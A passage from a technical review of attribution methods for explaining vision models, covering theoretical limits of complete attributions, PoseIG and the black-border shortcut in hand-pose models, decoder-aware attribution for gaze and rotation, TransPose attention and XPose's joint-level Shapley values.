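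Two models with a single input show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 2. Model A outputs half its input, so it gives 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 as the input reaches 2. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in the input from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient would distinguish them, since their slopes at 2 are 0.5 and −1. If B's output instead fell to 0 at an input of 2, its attribution would be 0 even though the output would be very sensitive to the input there.

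Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two possibilities, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each. The theorem shows that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better than guessing:

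specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Two conditions must hold. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The model must also belong to a family that can bend the way B does, such as ordinary neural networks with ReLU layers.

This worst-case result shows that an attribution can't guarantee the right answer for every model in the family, but trained classifiers may behave more regularly than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examine average cases. They prove that the methods fail with substantial probability for a family of simple polynomial models, and they report failures on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They also cite researchers who made this mistake in a study of clinical trials, taking Shapley values close to zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

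The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which describe the model's behaviour near the input and can mislead when the change in question is large. Complete and linear methods can still show how the output will respond if the model is linear, and extra assumptions about the data or the training could in principle make this possible for other models. Outside these cases, completeness still means that the attributions correctly divide up the total difference from the baseline, but they don't show what would happen if one part changed a little.

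To test how one specific change affects a model's prediction, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change many times and running the model each time. This approach suits the source tag in the horse pictures, because a researcher can add or remove the tag in many pictures and count how often the prediction changes. But someone has to suspect the tag first, and an attribution map can raise that suspicion.

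## Tracing a predicted body joint back to image pixels

In *Analyzing and Diagnosing Pose Estimation with Attributions*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined a model that locates the joints of a hand. The model was most accurate on the knuckles, although its attribution maps for them lay mostly on the background. It turned out to be using black borders that the training software had added to the pictures.

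The maps came from Pose Integrated Gradients (PoseIG), which adapts Integrated Gradients to joint positions. He and colleagues call it the first explanation technique designed for pose estimation. *TransPose* (2020) had already presented attention maps as evidence for where a pose model places each joint, but only for its own transformer design. PoseIG works on any pose model with usable gradients, so researchers can use it to compare designs.

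### Turning a position into one number

To reduce a joint's two or three coordinates to a single target, PoseIG uses the distance d between the predicted position and the true one:

S = exp(−c d²), with c = 0.3

S is 1 when the prediction is exactly right and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The slope in the table is the rate at which S falls as d increases.

| Distance d | Target S | Slope |
|---|---|---|
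| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.301 | 0.361 |
| 5 | 0.00055 | 0.0017 |

This target avoids the cancelling that makes a sum of coordinates unreliable, because S falls whenever a correctly placed joint moves, whatever the direction.

However, S barely changes when the error is large. A pixel that reduces the error from 6 to 5 raises S by only about 0.0005, so it gets almost no credit. How often this happens depends on the unit of d, which the paper doesn't state. If each joint-heatmap cell covers 4 by 4 pixels, as in ViTPose, an error of 5 pixels is 1.25 cells. S is then 0.63 if d is measured in cells, but 0.0006 if it is measured in pixels. In the supplement, He and colleagues show that changing c or the output space changes both the map and the indices computed from it, even for the same model and picture.

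The gradient of S also doesn't reflect some movements of the prediction. S depends only on the distance between the prediction and the true position, so a tiny movement at right angles to the line between them leaves S unchanged. At the true position, a tiny movement in any direction leaves S unchanged. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove a related result that, for models that predict directions, any fixed, smooth, single-number target has points where it doesn't respond to any small change in the prediction. PoseIG reduces the problem by collecting gradients at many points along a path instead of only at the final picture.

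Models that output joint heatmaps need one more step, because the position of a heatmap's highest cell jumps from cell to cell and so has no useful gradient. He and colleagues replace it with the soft-argmax, an average of all positions in which higher cells get larger weights. Suppose a heatmap for the left knee has peaks over both knees, at horizontal positions 10 and 30, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The soft-argmax is 16, while the usual decoder would return 10. The attribution map would then explain position 16, which lies between the knees and which the model never predicts.

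### Explaining the error or the prediction

S depends on the joint's true position, which a human annotator marks and which is rarely available for images outside a test set. Because S measures how close the prediction is to that position, a PoseIG map shows which pixels moved the prediction towards or away from it. If a model puts the left wrist on a chair, the map shows an engineer which pixels kept the prediction away from the real wrist, but the engineer has to infer which ones led the model to choose the chair.

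Without an annotation, a user could replace the true position with the model's own final prediction. S would then be 1 for the original picture by definition. If the model's prediction for the blurred picture lay 3 units away, S would start at 0.07 and the attributions should add up to 0.93. This map would explain the position the model chose, whether right or wrong. He and colleagues studied a different question, so their findings might not apply to this map.

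### Starting from a blurred picture

To show how a plain baseline hides pixels of its own colour, He and colleagues painted the whole person black in one picture and white in another. The map with a black baseline overlooked the black figure, and the map with a white baseline overlooked the white one. PoseIG therefore starts from a blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it:

γ(α) = x blurred with a Gaussian of width 19(1 − α)

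Here x is the picture and α runs from 0 to 1. The researchers chose blur because outlines and edges matter for locating joints, and blur removes them whatever their colour.

The blurred path comes from earlier work. *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (Gu and Dong, 2020) used one to explain networks that enlarge low-resolution pictures. Gu and Dong argue that fading in a picture along a straight line produces unnatural intermediate images. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) adds that removing information from a picture should never create new features. Gaussian blur meets this condition, because as the blur grows, no bright spot gets brighter and no dark spot gets darker.

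They also recommend blurring until the picture contains no information. PoseIG stops earlier, at a blur width of 19, which leaves coarse shapes visible. If a model can place a hip within 2 units of its true position from a blurred outline, S starts at 0.30, so the map can account for at most the remaining 0.70 and doesn't show how the model used the outline.

### Whether the attributions add up

The paper gives this formula for PoseIG, where x′ is the blurred picture:

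G = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x dα

A true path integral has a different form:

Gᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂γᵢ) × (∂γᵢ/∂α) dα

The printed formula multiplies a pixel's average slope by its total change. The path integral multiplies the slope at each point on the path by the speed at which the pixel is changing there. The two formulas agree on a straight path, because every pixel changes at a constant speed. On a blurred path the speed varies, so it can't be moved outside the integral.

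An example with one pixel shows the difference. Suppose the pixel's value is v = α², which rises from 0 to 1 along the path, and the score is min(4v, 1). The score reaches its maximum halfway along the path, when v is 0.25, so its slope with respect to v is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second, an average of 2. The printed formula multiplies this average by the pixel's total change of 1 and gives 2, although the score rose by only 1. The path integral multiplies the slope of 4 by only the 0.25 that the pixel changed in the first half, which gives 1.

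In real pictures, fine detail returns late on the path. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep only about 6 per cent of their contrast at a blur width of 3, so almost all of it returns in the last sixth of the path. The printed formula weights gradients from the first five sixths just as heavily, although the stripes are barely visible there.

The attributions add up to the change in S between the blurred and the original picture when they are computed with the true path integral, but generally not when they are computed with the printed formula. Gu and Dong, who use the true integral, recommend checking the sum against the change in the target, and found 100 steps along the path accurate enough. He et al. report no such check. Their software may well compute the true integral, since their blurred path and one of their indices match those of Gu and Dong, but the paper isn't clear on this.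 If the software uses the printed formula, the maps may divide the credit wrongly between coarse shapes and fine detail.

The attributions can have the correct sum, but that sum may be too small to be informative. If a prediction is 12 units off in the blurred picture and 10 units off in the original, S is below 10⁻¹³ in both, so the attributions add up to almost zero. Software that rescales the map for display can still make it look bright.

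### Three indices

He and colleagues summarise each map with three numbers. The foreground index compares the attribution on the person or hand with the average for the whole picture:

FI = mean attribution on the foreground / mean attribution in the picture

The foreground comes from a human-annotated outline, widened by 5 pixels. The locality index, LI, makes the same comparison for the area around one joint. It replaces the foreground mean with a weighted mean, in which the weights follow a Gaussian of width 2 centred on the joint's true position. The diffusion index measures how evenly the pixels share the attribution:

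DI = 100 × (1 − Σᵢⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2N²ḡ))

Here gᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, ḡ is the mean attribution and N is the number of pixels. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

A uniform map has an FI and an LI of 1 and a DI of 100. If a hand covers 40 per cent of the picture and gets 80 per cent of the attribution, FI is 2. The maximum FI is 2.5 for that hand but 1.25 for one that covers 80 per cent of the picture, so FI values are comparable only between pictures where the hands cover about the same share of the picture. A high DI means that many pixels contribute, but they need not be far apart. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over a quarter of the pixels has a DI of 25, whether those pixels form one patch or are scattered across the picture.

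Negative attributions complicate all three indices. Gu and Dong take absolute values before computing DI, but He and colleagues don't state whether they do. If they keep the signs, the sum in the denominator of FI and LI can be close to zero when the prediction is far off. If they take absolute values, a pixel that moved the prediction away from the joint counts the same as one that moved it closer.

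### Two checks on the maps

He and colleagues tested PoseIG on Simple Baseline, a convolutional model that outputs joint heatmaps. They altered each pixel in proportion to its attribution, then repeated the test with the same values moved to random places. The real maps changed the joint's error 1.57 to 5.17 times as much as the random ones, depending on the joint and on what replaced the pixels. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the random values are scattered over the whole picture, while the real map often covers a compact area that may hide the joint completely. Comparing the real map with a compact area in the wrong place would have been a harder test.

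They also replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. FI fell from 1.375 with 9 random layers to 0.884 with all 54, close to a uniform map's value of 1, so the maps depend on what the network learned. DI is harder to interpret because it rose from 13.58 to 21.06 over the same steps, but elsewhere in the supplement the same network has a mean DI of 22.89 with no random layers. Different pictures may explain the discrepancy, but as reported, DI barely distinguishes a trained network from a random one.

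### Where pose models find their evidence

To compare body pose models, the researchers used six networks and pictures from COCO. They computed the indices on the 300 samples where the models' performance differed most. This makes differences easier to see, but the gaps could be smaller on ordinary pictures, where most models do well.

Four of the six models learn to reproduce joint heatmaps: HRNet, TransPose and two sizes of Simple Baseline. RLE predicts coordinates directly. Integral Regression computes a heatmap internally but is trained only on the coordinates. RLE and Integral Regression had clearly lower LI than the other four, so they relied less on pixels close to the joint. He and colleagues conclude that the training objective probably matters most, because Integral Regression had low LI like RLE despite its internal heatmap. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one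 model for each kind of coordinate training. Training several networks that differ only in their objective would be a better test.

Using evidence from further away may help when a joint is hidden. In the researchers' example of a hidden knee, RLE and Integral Regression had smaller errors than HRNet and TransPose. *Dive Deeper into Integral Pose Regression*, by some of the same researchers, similarly reports that averaging over a joint heatmap beats picking its highest cell only in hard cases, although in theory it should always do so.

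The maps also differ between joints. The models locate wrists and ankles mostly from nearby pixels, but use more of the body to locate shoulders and hips. Clothing often hides the exact position of a hip, so a model may have to infer it from the torso and legs. The supplement contradicts the main paper twice on this pattern. Its text describes DI as rising towards the hands and feet instead of falling, and a figure caption describes LI as falling instead of rising. These are probably errors, because the example maps and the rest of the supplement agree with the main paper.

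The evidence is more spread out in hard cases. He and colleagues classed pictures as easy or hard by how many joints were present, how much of the body was hidden and how large the person was. DI was higher on hard pictures by 4.03 for the smaller Simple Baseline and by 2.17 for RLE, while FI was lower by 0.52 and 0.41. The researchers infer that the models use more of the background when the joint isn't visible. But errors are also larger in hard cases, with HRNet's average rising from 2.13 to 8.59. If S uses the same unit, an error of 8.59 gives a target below one billionth, so some of the spread may come from explaining a target that is almost flat.

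A model that uses more of the image isn't always more accurate. TransPose had a higher DI than the convolutional heatmap models, but its average error on hard cases was 9.47, worse than HRNet's. In one image where the left knee was hidden, it used the visible right knee and placed the left knee at the same spot. HRNet had a higher DI (26.63 against 22.89) and a higher LI (7.18 against 6.67) than the smaller Simple Baseline. It used more of the body for the hips and shoulders, and more local evidence for the wrists and ankles.

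For hands, accuracy correlated with FI rather than LI. Most joints with errors above 15 millimetres had extremely low FI. HandAR, a model that also learns to outline the hand, had higher FI and lower DI than three other models. This suggests that learning the outline directs a model towards the hand, although HandAR may differ from them in other ways too.

### Knuckles and black borders

The knuckle problem appeared in a model that predicts two-dimensional hand positions by coordinate regression. He and colleagues looked for suspicious predictions, those whose error and FI were both in the lowest quarter. These predictions, which they call low-interpretability, are accurate but rely little on the hand. If error and FI were unrelated, 6.25 per cent of predictions would meet both conditions by chance. The actual rate was 7.44 per cent for knuckles and 2.7 per cent for other joints. For the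 knuckle of the middle finger, it was 16.25 per cent.

The way most developers prepare training pictures may let a model locate a hand joint without looking at the hand. The software first crops the picture around the hand, then rotates or shifts the crop to add variety. Shifting the crop 15 pixels to the right leaves a black strip 15 pixels wide on the left. The middle knuckle is usually near the centre of the crop before the shift, so a model can work out its new position from the width of the strip.

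The researchers tested this explanation by training two other versions of the model. For one, they shifted and rotated the full picture before cropping, so real background filled the edges. For the other, they kept the usual order but moved the centre of each crop at random by up to 20 pixels, so that a border no longer revealed the knuckle's position. They tested all three models on ordinary pictures and on ones with altered crop positions and sizes. The errors below are presumably in pixels.

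| Training | Knuckles, ordinary | Knuckles, altered | Other joints, ordinary | Other joints, altered | Low-interpretability, middle knuckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, then shift | 12.46 | 43.89 | 15.23 | 41.04 | 16.25% |
| Shift, then crop | 12.56 | 12.87 | 16.49 | 17.27 | 10.00% |
| Crop noise added | 12.30 | 11.68 | 14.93 | 15.14 | 6.56% |

When the crops changed, the error on knuckles more than tripled with the usual training but hardly changed with either remedy. This is strong evidence for the shortcut, and it doesn't depend on the maps, because it comes from retraining the model and measuring its errors. Crop noise also lowered the low-interpretability rate almost to the 6.25 per cent expected by chance.

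The problem was also wider than the maps suggested. On the altered crops, errors for the other joints were almost as large as those for the knuckles, although the other joints' low-interpretability rate was only 2.7 per cent. The average FI barely revealed the problem either. On ordinary pictures, it was 1.75 for knuckles with the usual training and 1.85 with crop noise. On the altered crops, the faulty model's FI for knuckles rose to 2.28 even though its error also rose sharply, perhaps because the hands filled a different share of the picture. It was more useful to find accurate predictions with unusually little attribution on the hand and then examine their maps.

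### One joint in another's place

The second fault He and colleagues studied is keypoint inversion, in which a model places one joint at the position of another. They count an inversion when the prediction for joint A is within 5 pixels of joint B's true position and more than 5 pixels from A's own. For the smaller Simple Baseline, inversions made up about 16.7 per cent of errors above 10 pixels.

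The most frequent kind was child-as-parent (28.7 per cent), in which a joint appears at the position of its neighbour closer to the trunk, such as an ankle at the knee. Next came swaps between left and right (21.2 per cent) and parent-as-child (10.7 per cent), such as an elbow at the wrist. Other pairs accounted for 3.4 per cent. These figures add up to 64 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

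To see where the evidence came from, the researchers took the attribution map for joint A and computed LI around joint B. In the left-right swaps, pixels near the wrong joint had on average 5.37 times the attribution of the image as a whole. This supports the idea that the model mistook one joint for the other, though seeing the prediction land on the wrong knee would probably suggest the same thing. Swaps can be detected without attribution, by comparing the predicted and true positions.

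They added a small graph network that receives the 17 joint heatmaps and combines each joint's heatmap with those of the joints connected to it in the skeleton. They trained only this network, not the original model. Child-as-parent inversions fell by 68.6 per cent, parent-as-child by 49.5 per cent and other pairs by 38.2 per cent. The number of left ankles placed at the left knee dropped from 101 to 14. But swaps between left and right rose by 12.2 per cent. If the shares above all refer to the same total, inversions fell by about 37 per cent overall.

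The layout of the graph may explain the increase. He and colleagues connect the left knee to the left hip and the left ankle, but not to the right knee. If a model places an ankle at the knee, the lower leg has a length of zero, and the connection between the two joints can reveal the mistake. If a model swaps both the knees and the ankles, each lower leg still has a normal length, so the connections give little sign of the mistake. The maps offer weak support for any explanation here, since LI around the opposite joint rose only from 4.26 to 4.30 in the refined model's left-right swaps.

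### Later work

No independent replication of these results seems to have appeared by October 2026, and little later work discusses PoseIG. Semov's bachelor's thesis on cricket shots, *Adapting Explainable AI methods for multi-target tasks* (2025), criticises PoseIG for explaining each joint in isolation, but doesn't test it. The criticism is fair for the maps, although LI around a second joint gives some information about pairs. *XPose* (2024) uses Shapley values to measure how much groups of joints, rather than pixels, contribute to the predicted pose.

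Newer pose models address similar faults directly. In *CIGPose*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to remove the influence of context from a model's internal features, then use a graph network to keep the predicted skeleton anatomically plausible. They report a record average precision of 67.0 per cent on COCO-WholeBody, a benchmark that includes the face, hands and feet. That score measures accuracy, so the model could still be relying on shortcuts that work on the benchmark's images.

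## Coordinates, rotations and dependence between joints

Explaining a joint position, a gaze direction or an object's rotation is harder than explaining a class score because the network's raw output contains information that the final prediction leaves out, and because the parts of a prediction can depend on one another. For example, the position of the knee limits where the ankle can be.

### Credit for changes that the decoder discards

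In the gaze model that Bin Zaqy and Bent use as an example, the decoder divides the network's vector z by its length. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both give the direction (0.6, 0.8). If part of the image doubles the vector without changing its direction, the sum of the raw coordinates rises from 7 to 14. A map that explains this sum marks that part of the image as important, although it had no effect on the predicted gaze.

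The remedy is to include the decoder when computing the gradient. Its derivative is

Dπ(z) = (1/‖z‖) (I − ppᵀ), with p = z/‖z‖

The matrix I − ppᵀ removes the part of a change that lies along the arrow and keeps the part at right angles to it. At (3, 4), a change of (0.3, 0.4) only lengthens the arrow, so the formula maps it to zero. A change of (−0.4, 0.3) turns the arrow, and the formula maps it to (−0.08, 0.06).

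For Integrated Gradients, it also matters where on the path this correction happens. Bin Zaqy and Bent give an example with two inputs:

f(a, b) = e^b (sin a, cos a)

Input a sets an arrow's angle and input b sets only its length. The path runs straight from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1). One version of the method computes Integrated Gradients for each raw coordinate, then combines the results using the arrow at the end of the path, (e, 0). The combination is −e times the attribution for the cosine coordinate. For b, that attribution is the average of e^τ cos(πτ/2) as τ goes from 0 to 1, or about 0.943, so b receives −2.56. The corrected version takes the gradient of the decoded angle at every point on the path. That angle equals a, so b receives 0.

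| Input | Corrected only at the end | Corrected along the path |
|---|---|---|
| a (angle) | 5.28 | 1.57 |
| b (length only) | −2.56 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.72 | 1.57 |

The right-hand column adds up to π/2, the change in the angle. This is guaranteed only for single angles, not for directions in space or rotations. An input can also receive credit when the prediction ends where it began. For example, if the angle is x₁ − x₂ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the corrected version gives them 1 and −1, because changing either input alone would have turned the arrow.

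### Movements that a single number misses

A target that is a single number can hide the picture's influence on a direction, even when the arrow's length is ignored. For a direction of length one, the sum sin θ + cos θ is highest at 45 degrees, where a tiny turn either way barely changes it. An attribution method would assign almost no credit there, however strongly the picture influenced the angle. Every smooth function on a circle or sphere has a highest and a lowest point, so choosing another formula only moves the problem to other directions. Even away from those points, a single number for a direction in space changes when the direction turns slightly one way, but barely changes when it turns at right angles to that.

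Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore compute a separate map for each raw coordinate, which gives a vector of values at each pixel. They apply the decoder's derivative to each vector and rank the pixels by the length of the corrected vector. This takes three backward passes for a gaze direction and four for a quaternion, a common way to write a rotation as four numbers.

### How much the correction helps

In the synthetic tests, the left half of each picture determined the prediction, and stripes in the right half determined only the length of the raw output. Separate branches of the network processed the two halves, so any attribution on the right half was an error. Grad-CAM weighted by the size of the raw gradients placed about half of its attribution on the right for flat angles, 72 per cent for directions in space and a quarter for rotations. Including the decoder reduced this share to below 0.1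 per cent.

The 72 per cent comes from only 30 test pictures and a network built to keep the two kinds of information apart. When a single network processed both halves, the two versions of Grad-CAM differed by less than one percentage point. That network was also deeper, so Bin Zaqy and Bent trained 35 more networks that mixed the two branches to different degrees. The advantage of including the decoder, measured with plain gradients, shrank from 63 to 40 percentage points as the mixing increased. Ordinary networks share most of their layers between outputs, so their error may be much smaller than 72 per cent.

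The version of the deletion test used for real photographs measures how many degrees the prediction moves, so higher numbers are better. All figures below are averages over five training runs of ResNet18, a small convolutional network.

| Task and share of pixels deleted | Sum of raw coordinates | Decoder included |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze, 10% | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| Gaze, average of 10% to 90% | 8.0° | 9.1° |
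| Object rotation from four raw numbers, average | 47.8° | 56.6° |
| Object rotation from six raw numbers, average | 48.9° | 63.0° |

At 10 per cent deletion, the gaze prediction moved 44 per cent further with the corrected map, but this advantage had disappeared by 70 per cent.

Ignoring length doesn't explain these gains. The gaze network already scales its arrow to length one, so length has no gradient. For object rotation from six numbers, the researchers also tried explaining the sum of the entries of the decoded rotation matrix, which ignores everything the decoder discards but is still a single number. Its map moved the prediction by 49.2 degrees, hardly more than the map for the raw sum. Most of the 14.1-degree gain therefore seems to come from registering movement in every direction. Some of it may come from a difference in processing, because the software applied a ReLU to the two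 single-number maps but not to the full one. Such details can matter a good deal. For rotation from four numbers, LayerCAM, a Grad-CAM variant that drops negative gradients at each position, beat the plain corrected map by 2.6 degrees while still explaining the raw sum.

Results were mixed for circular regression, where the output wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks estimated the time of day from photographs of plants. Corrected Grad-CAM moved the prediction further than the raw sum on two networks and less far on the other two, with only one training run each. Correcting Integrated Gradients changed the average movement by at most 0.03 hours out of 6 to 8. In a smaller comparison of six Grad-CAM targets, the two that ignore length had the lowest deletion scores. Bin Zaqy and Bent don't conclude that the deletion test is wrong, since a gradient describes small changes and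 deletion makes large ones, but a correct target doesn't guarantee a better score.

Sliding occlusion avoids both problems if the software measures how far the decoded prediction moves in any direction. On one trained gaze network, it produced an average movement of 11.0 degrees, compared with 9.5 for corrected Grad-CAM, but required 169 runs per picture.

The word "pose" in these experiments means the orientation of an object in a photograph. Bin Zaqy and Bent did not test body joints.

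### What carries over to joint heatmaps

Part of the argument does apply to body pose. The following derivation from the soft-argmax formula is not a published result. Bin Zaqy and Bent mention only the counterpart for the softmax in classifiers.

If hᵤ is the heatmap score at position u, the soft-argmax position is

x̂ = Σᵤ pᵤ u, with pᵤ = exp(hᵤ) / Σᵥ exp(hᵥ)

Adding a constant c to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c). Suppose a joint heatmap has a score of 2 at horizontal position 10 and 1 at position 30, with all other cells negligible. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the predicted position is 15.4. If part of the picture adds 5 to both scores, the position is still 15.4. That part would get a value of 5 in a map explaining the height of the peak, but 0 in a map explaining the position.

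The gradient gives the same result. The slope of the position with respect to one cell's score is pᵤ(u − x̂), which is −3.9 for the cell at 10 and +3.9 for the cell at 30, so raising both scores equally has no effect. A heatmap of 64 by 48 cells has 3,072 scores and the position has two coordinates, so a small change can go in 3,070 independent directions without moving the joint. In Bin Zaqy and Bent's experiments, however, the proportion of discarded dimensions did not predict how much the correction helped, so this count doesn't mean that maps based on raw heatmap scores are almost entirely wrong.

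The effect of adding a constant to the scores depends on the decoder. The joint's position also stays the same if the decoder picks the highest-scoring cell, but it changes if the decoder divides each score by the sum of the scores. In that case, the joint in the example would move from 16.7 to 19.2.

An explanation of where a model placed the wrist needs a target computed after the decoder, as in PoseIG. Models that output coordinates directly have no decoder, but each joint still has two coordinates, so an engineer could compute a gradient for each and rank pixels by the combined length, √(gₓ² + gᵧ²). A patch that pushes the wrist five pixels right and five up would then score about 7, whereas adding the two gradients would cancel them to zero. For 17 joints this takes 34 backward passes. The method extends the argument, and no experiments on body joints support it yet.

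### Reading dependence from attention

Even a correct map for one joint doesn't directly show how that joint depends on the others. When an ankle is hidden, a model can estimate its position from the knee and hip. The model in *RAMP* (2026), which treats the body as a tree of connected joints, learned such dependencies from stick figures. The quantities it inferred at each joint correlated strongly with the directions of the limbs attached to that joint.

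*TransPose* looks for such dependence in a pose model's attention weights. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of features, and attention layers mix the cells of this grid. The final steps convert the cells into joint heatmaps with little or no further mixing. To explain a joint's predicted position, the researchers find the cell i where the joint's heatmap peaks and mark every cell j with an attention weight Aᵢⱼ above 0.00075 in the last attention layer. They call the marked cells the joint's dependency area. Column j of the attention matrix shows which cells draw on cell j.

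The paper supports this reading with an approximate gradient:

∂hᵢ/∂xⱼ ≈ Aᵢⱼ K + B

Here hᵢ is the list of joint scores at cell i, xⱼ is the list of cell j's features entering the last attention layer, and K and B are the same for every cell. If the formula were exact, the model's sensitivity to a cell would depend only on its attention weight. The formula is only approximate because its derivation treats the layers after attention as linear and the attention weights as fixed, although the weights change with xⱼ. The formula also describes sensitivity rather than contribution and, like attention rollout, ignores how strong a cell's own features are.

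In *TransPose*'s examples, attention spreads widely in the early layers and narrows towards the joints in the last one. By the last layer, a cell beside the left knee may already contain information from the right leg, so a compact dependency area doesn't prove that the model used only local evidence.

In one of the paper's examples, a person's left ankle is hidden behind a dog, and the dependency area covers the surroundings of the ankle, the left upper leg and joints on the right leg. Two versions of the model placed the same people's joints at the same positions but attended to different areas. The version built on ResNet attended mostly to the area around each joint, while the one built on HRNet also attended to distant joints, including those on the opposite side of the body. The fixed threshold can't explain this difference, because it was stricter for the HRNet version, which had the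 wider areas. The HRNet version has 3,072 cells and an average weight of about 0.0003, while the ResNet version has 768 cells and an average of about 0.0013, well above the threshold.

*TransPose*'s evidence for these dependencies is a set of example maps. A more direct test would be to cover the right leg and check whether the predicted left ankle moves. In an example from He and colleagues, TransPose placed a hidden left knee on the visible right knee. This fits the idea that the model uses the opposite leg, but it is a single case. *DSR-Net* (2026), a model for three-dimensional pose, offers similar evidence by drawing its strongest learned links between joints over the skeleton. Some of these links run across the torso and limbs. The drawing shows which joints the network connects, but not how far a prediction would move if one of those joints were missing.

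### Covering one joint to test another

To measure dependence between joints, *XPose* "removes" a joint by covering the pixels around its annotated position with masks of random size and shape. It then measures the average precision for every joint on the COCO dataset, a score out of 100 for how well predictions match the annotations. The method needs labelled pictures because it relies on these annotations. Its main results describe a model's accuracy over a dataset, not the reasons for one predicted position.

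| Joint measured | Precision, nothing covered | Loss when covered itself | Loss when another joint is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 76.1 | 20.6 | 5.3 (left eye) |
| Left eye | 77.5 | 7.1 | 9.3 (nose) |
| Left wrist | 73.2 | 27.3 | 9.4 (left elbow) |
| Left hip | 76.0 | 4.3 | 2.2 (left knee) |

No joint's precision falls close to zero, so the model can often place a joint whose surroundings it can't see. *XPose* states that every joint loses the most precision when it is covered itself, but by its own figures both eyes lose more when the nose is covered. The nose and eyes are close together, so a mask over the nose probably also hides part of the eyes. The left wrist similarly loses 3.0 points when the left hip is covered and 2.9 when the left shoulder is, perhaps because a hanging hand is next to the hip. Covering pixels can't distinguish a joint the model uses as evidence from one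 that is merely nearby.

#### Grouping the joints

Computing exact Shapley values for 17 joints requires testing all 2¹⁷ = 131,072 sets of visible joints. *XPose* divides the joints into five groups, with five joints in the head and three in each arm and leg. It computes Shapley values for the joints within each group, then for the five groups. The head has 32 subsets, the four limbs have 8 each, and the five groups have another 32, which makes 96 in total. Sampling 100 random orders of the 17 joints would also have reduced the number of sets, to about 1,600, without grouping the joints.

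The groups come from a score for each pair of joints, which adds the measured influence to a term for anatomical connection. *XPose* notes that the result matches the structure of the body, but the anatomical term largely ensures this. For the left elbow and left wrist, the published value is 0.19 for measured influence and 0.75 for the anatomical term.

Grouping also hides how individual joints in different limbs affect each other. The right leg accounts for 16.1 per cent of the left leg's group value, but the method gives no separate value for the right knee's effect on the left knee. An engineer would want to examine this pair, because swaps between left and right were among the most common errors in He and colleagues' study. *XPose* attributes the 16.1 per cent to legs that overlap in the picture, where covering one also hides the other. If so, even the group value is partly a result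 of the masking.

The method then rescales the values to add up to 100 per cent, which removes information about their original size. Covering the left hip lowers precision by 4.3 points and covering the right wrist lowers it by 27.4, but after rescaling the two joints look almost equally dependent on their own pixels. Within its own limb, the left hip accounts for 68.8 per cent of its value and the right wrist for 68.5 per cent.

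#### Training with covered joints

*XPose* also uses the groups in training, to teach pose models to infer a hidden joint from its neighbours. In several groups in the same picture, the software covers a randomly chosen joint with a rectangle of noise and leaves the rest of the group visible. The researchers compared this with ordinary training and with random erasing, which covers rectangles anywhere in the picture.

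| Model | Ordinary training | Random erasing | Joints covered by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 74.5 | 74.9 | 75.5 |
| HigherHRNet | 66.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| PolarPose | 68.5 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

These scores are for pictures with no hidden joints. At every level of occlusion tested, covering joints by group beat random erasing by 0.2 to 0.6 points. It is encouraging that this held for three different models, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much of such small gaps is chance. The advantage doesn't grow as more joints are hidden. For HRNet it shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2 when three quarters of the joints are hidden, though few visible neighbours then remain from which to infer the hidden joints.

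*XPose* presents the gains as proof that explanations can improve pose models, but the training procedure uses only the groups, which the researchers formed before computing any Shapley values. The gains would be the same if every Shapley value were wrong. Anyone could have written down the same five groups from a drawing of the body. It also isn't clear that the groups matter, because the procedure differs from random erasing both in aiming at joints and in choosing one per group. Training with the same rectangles on joints from shuffled groups would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

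## Explaining action recognition across space and time

A video has far more positions for an attribution method to score than a photograph, about 800,000 in a clip of 16 frames, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing. If a method hides one frame of a person closing a door, the network can get the same evidence from the frames on either side, so the hidden frame seems unimportant. The same problem arose with the bow and the sail in a photograph, but in video almost all the evidence is repeated in neighbouring frames.

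Hiding part of a video can also add movement that wasn't in the original. If a grey square covers the left of the picture in one frame and the right in the next, the model's score may change because the square seems to jump across the picture. A square that stays still avoids this, but it hides a runner only in the few frames when the runner passes behind it.

### Tracing the score back through time

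Many earlier action recognisers combined two networks. A convolutional network turned each frame into a list of features, and a recurrent network processed these lists in order, updating an internal memory after each one. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, trace a class score back through both. Their method starts with a total of 1 at the chosen class and shares it out among the neurons below, layer by layer and frame by frame. The share that passes from neuron j to neuron i is

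P(i | j) = Zⱼ aᵢ wᵢⱼ if wᵢⱼ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

where aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between the two neurons, and Zⱼ scales the shares so that they add up to 1. This is the z⁺-rule of relevance propagation, applied to probabilities. It requires neuron outputs that are never negative, so Bargal and colleagues built their recurrent networks with ReLU instead of the usual functions. They report similar accuracy, but most existing recurrent networks would need the same change before anyone could use the method on them.

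At the frame features, the method divides each share by the total over all frames and neurons, so the frames split a fixed amount. It then passes each frame's portion down through the convolutional network to produce a coarse map of the picture.

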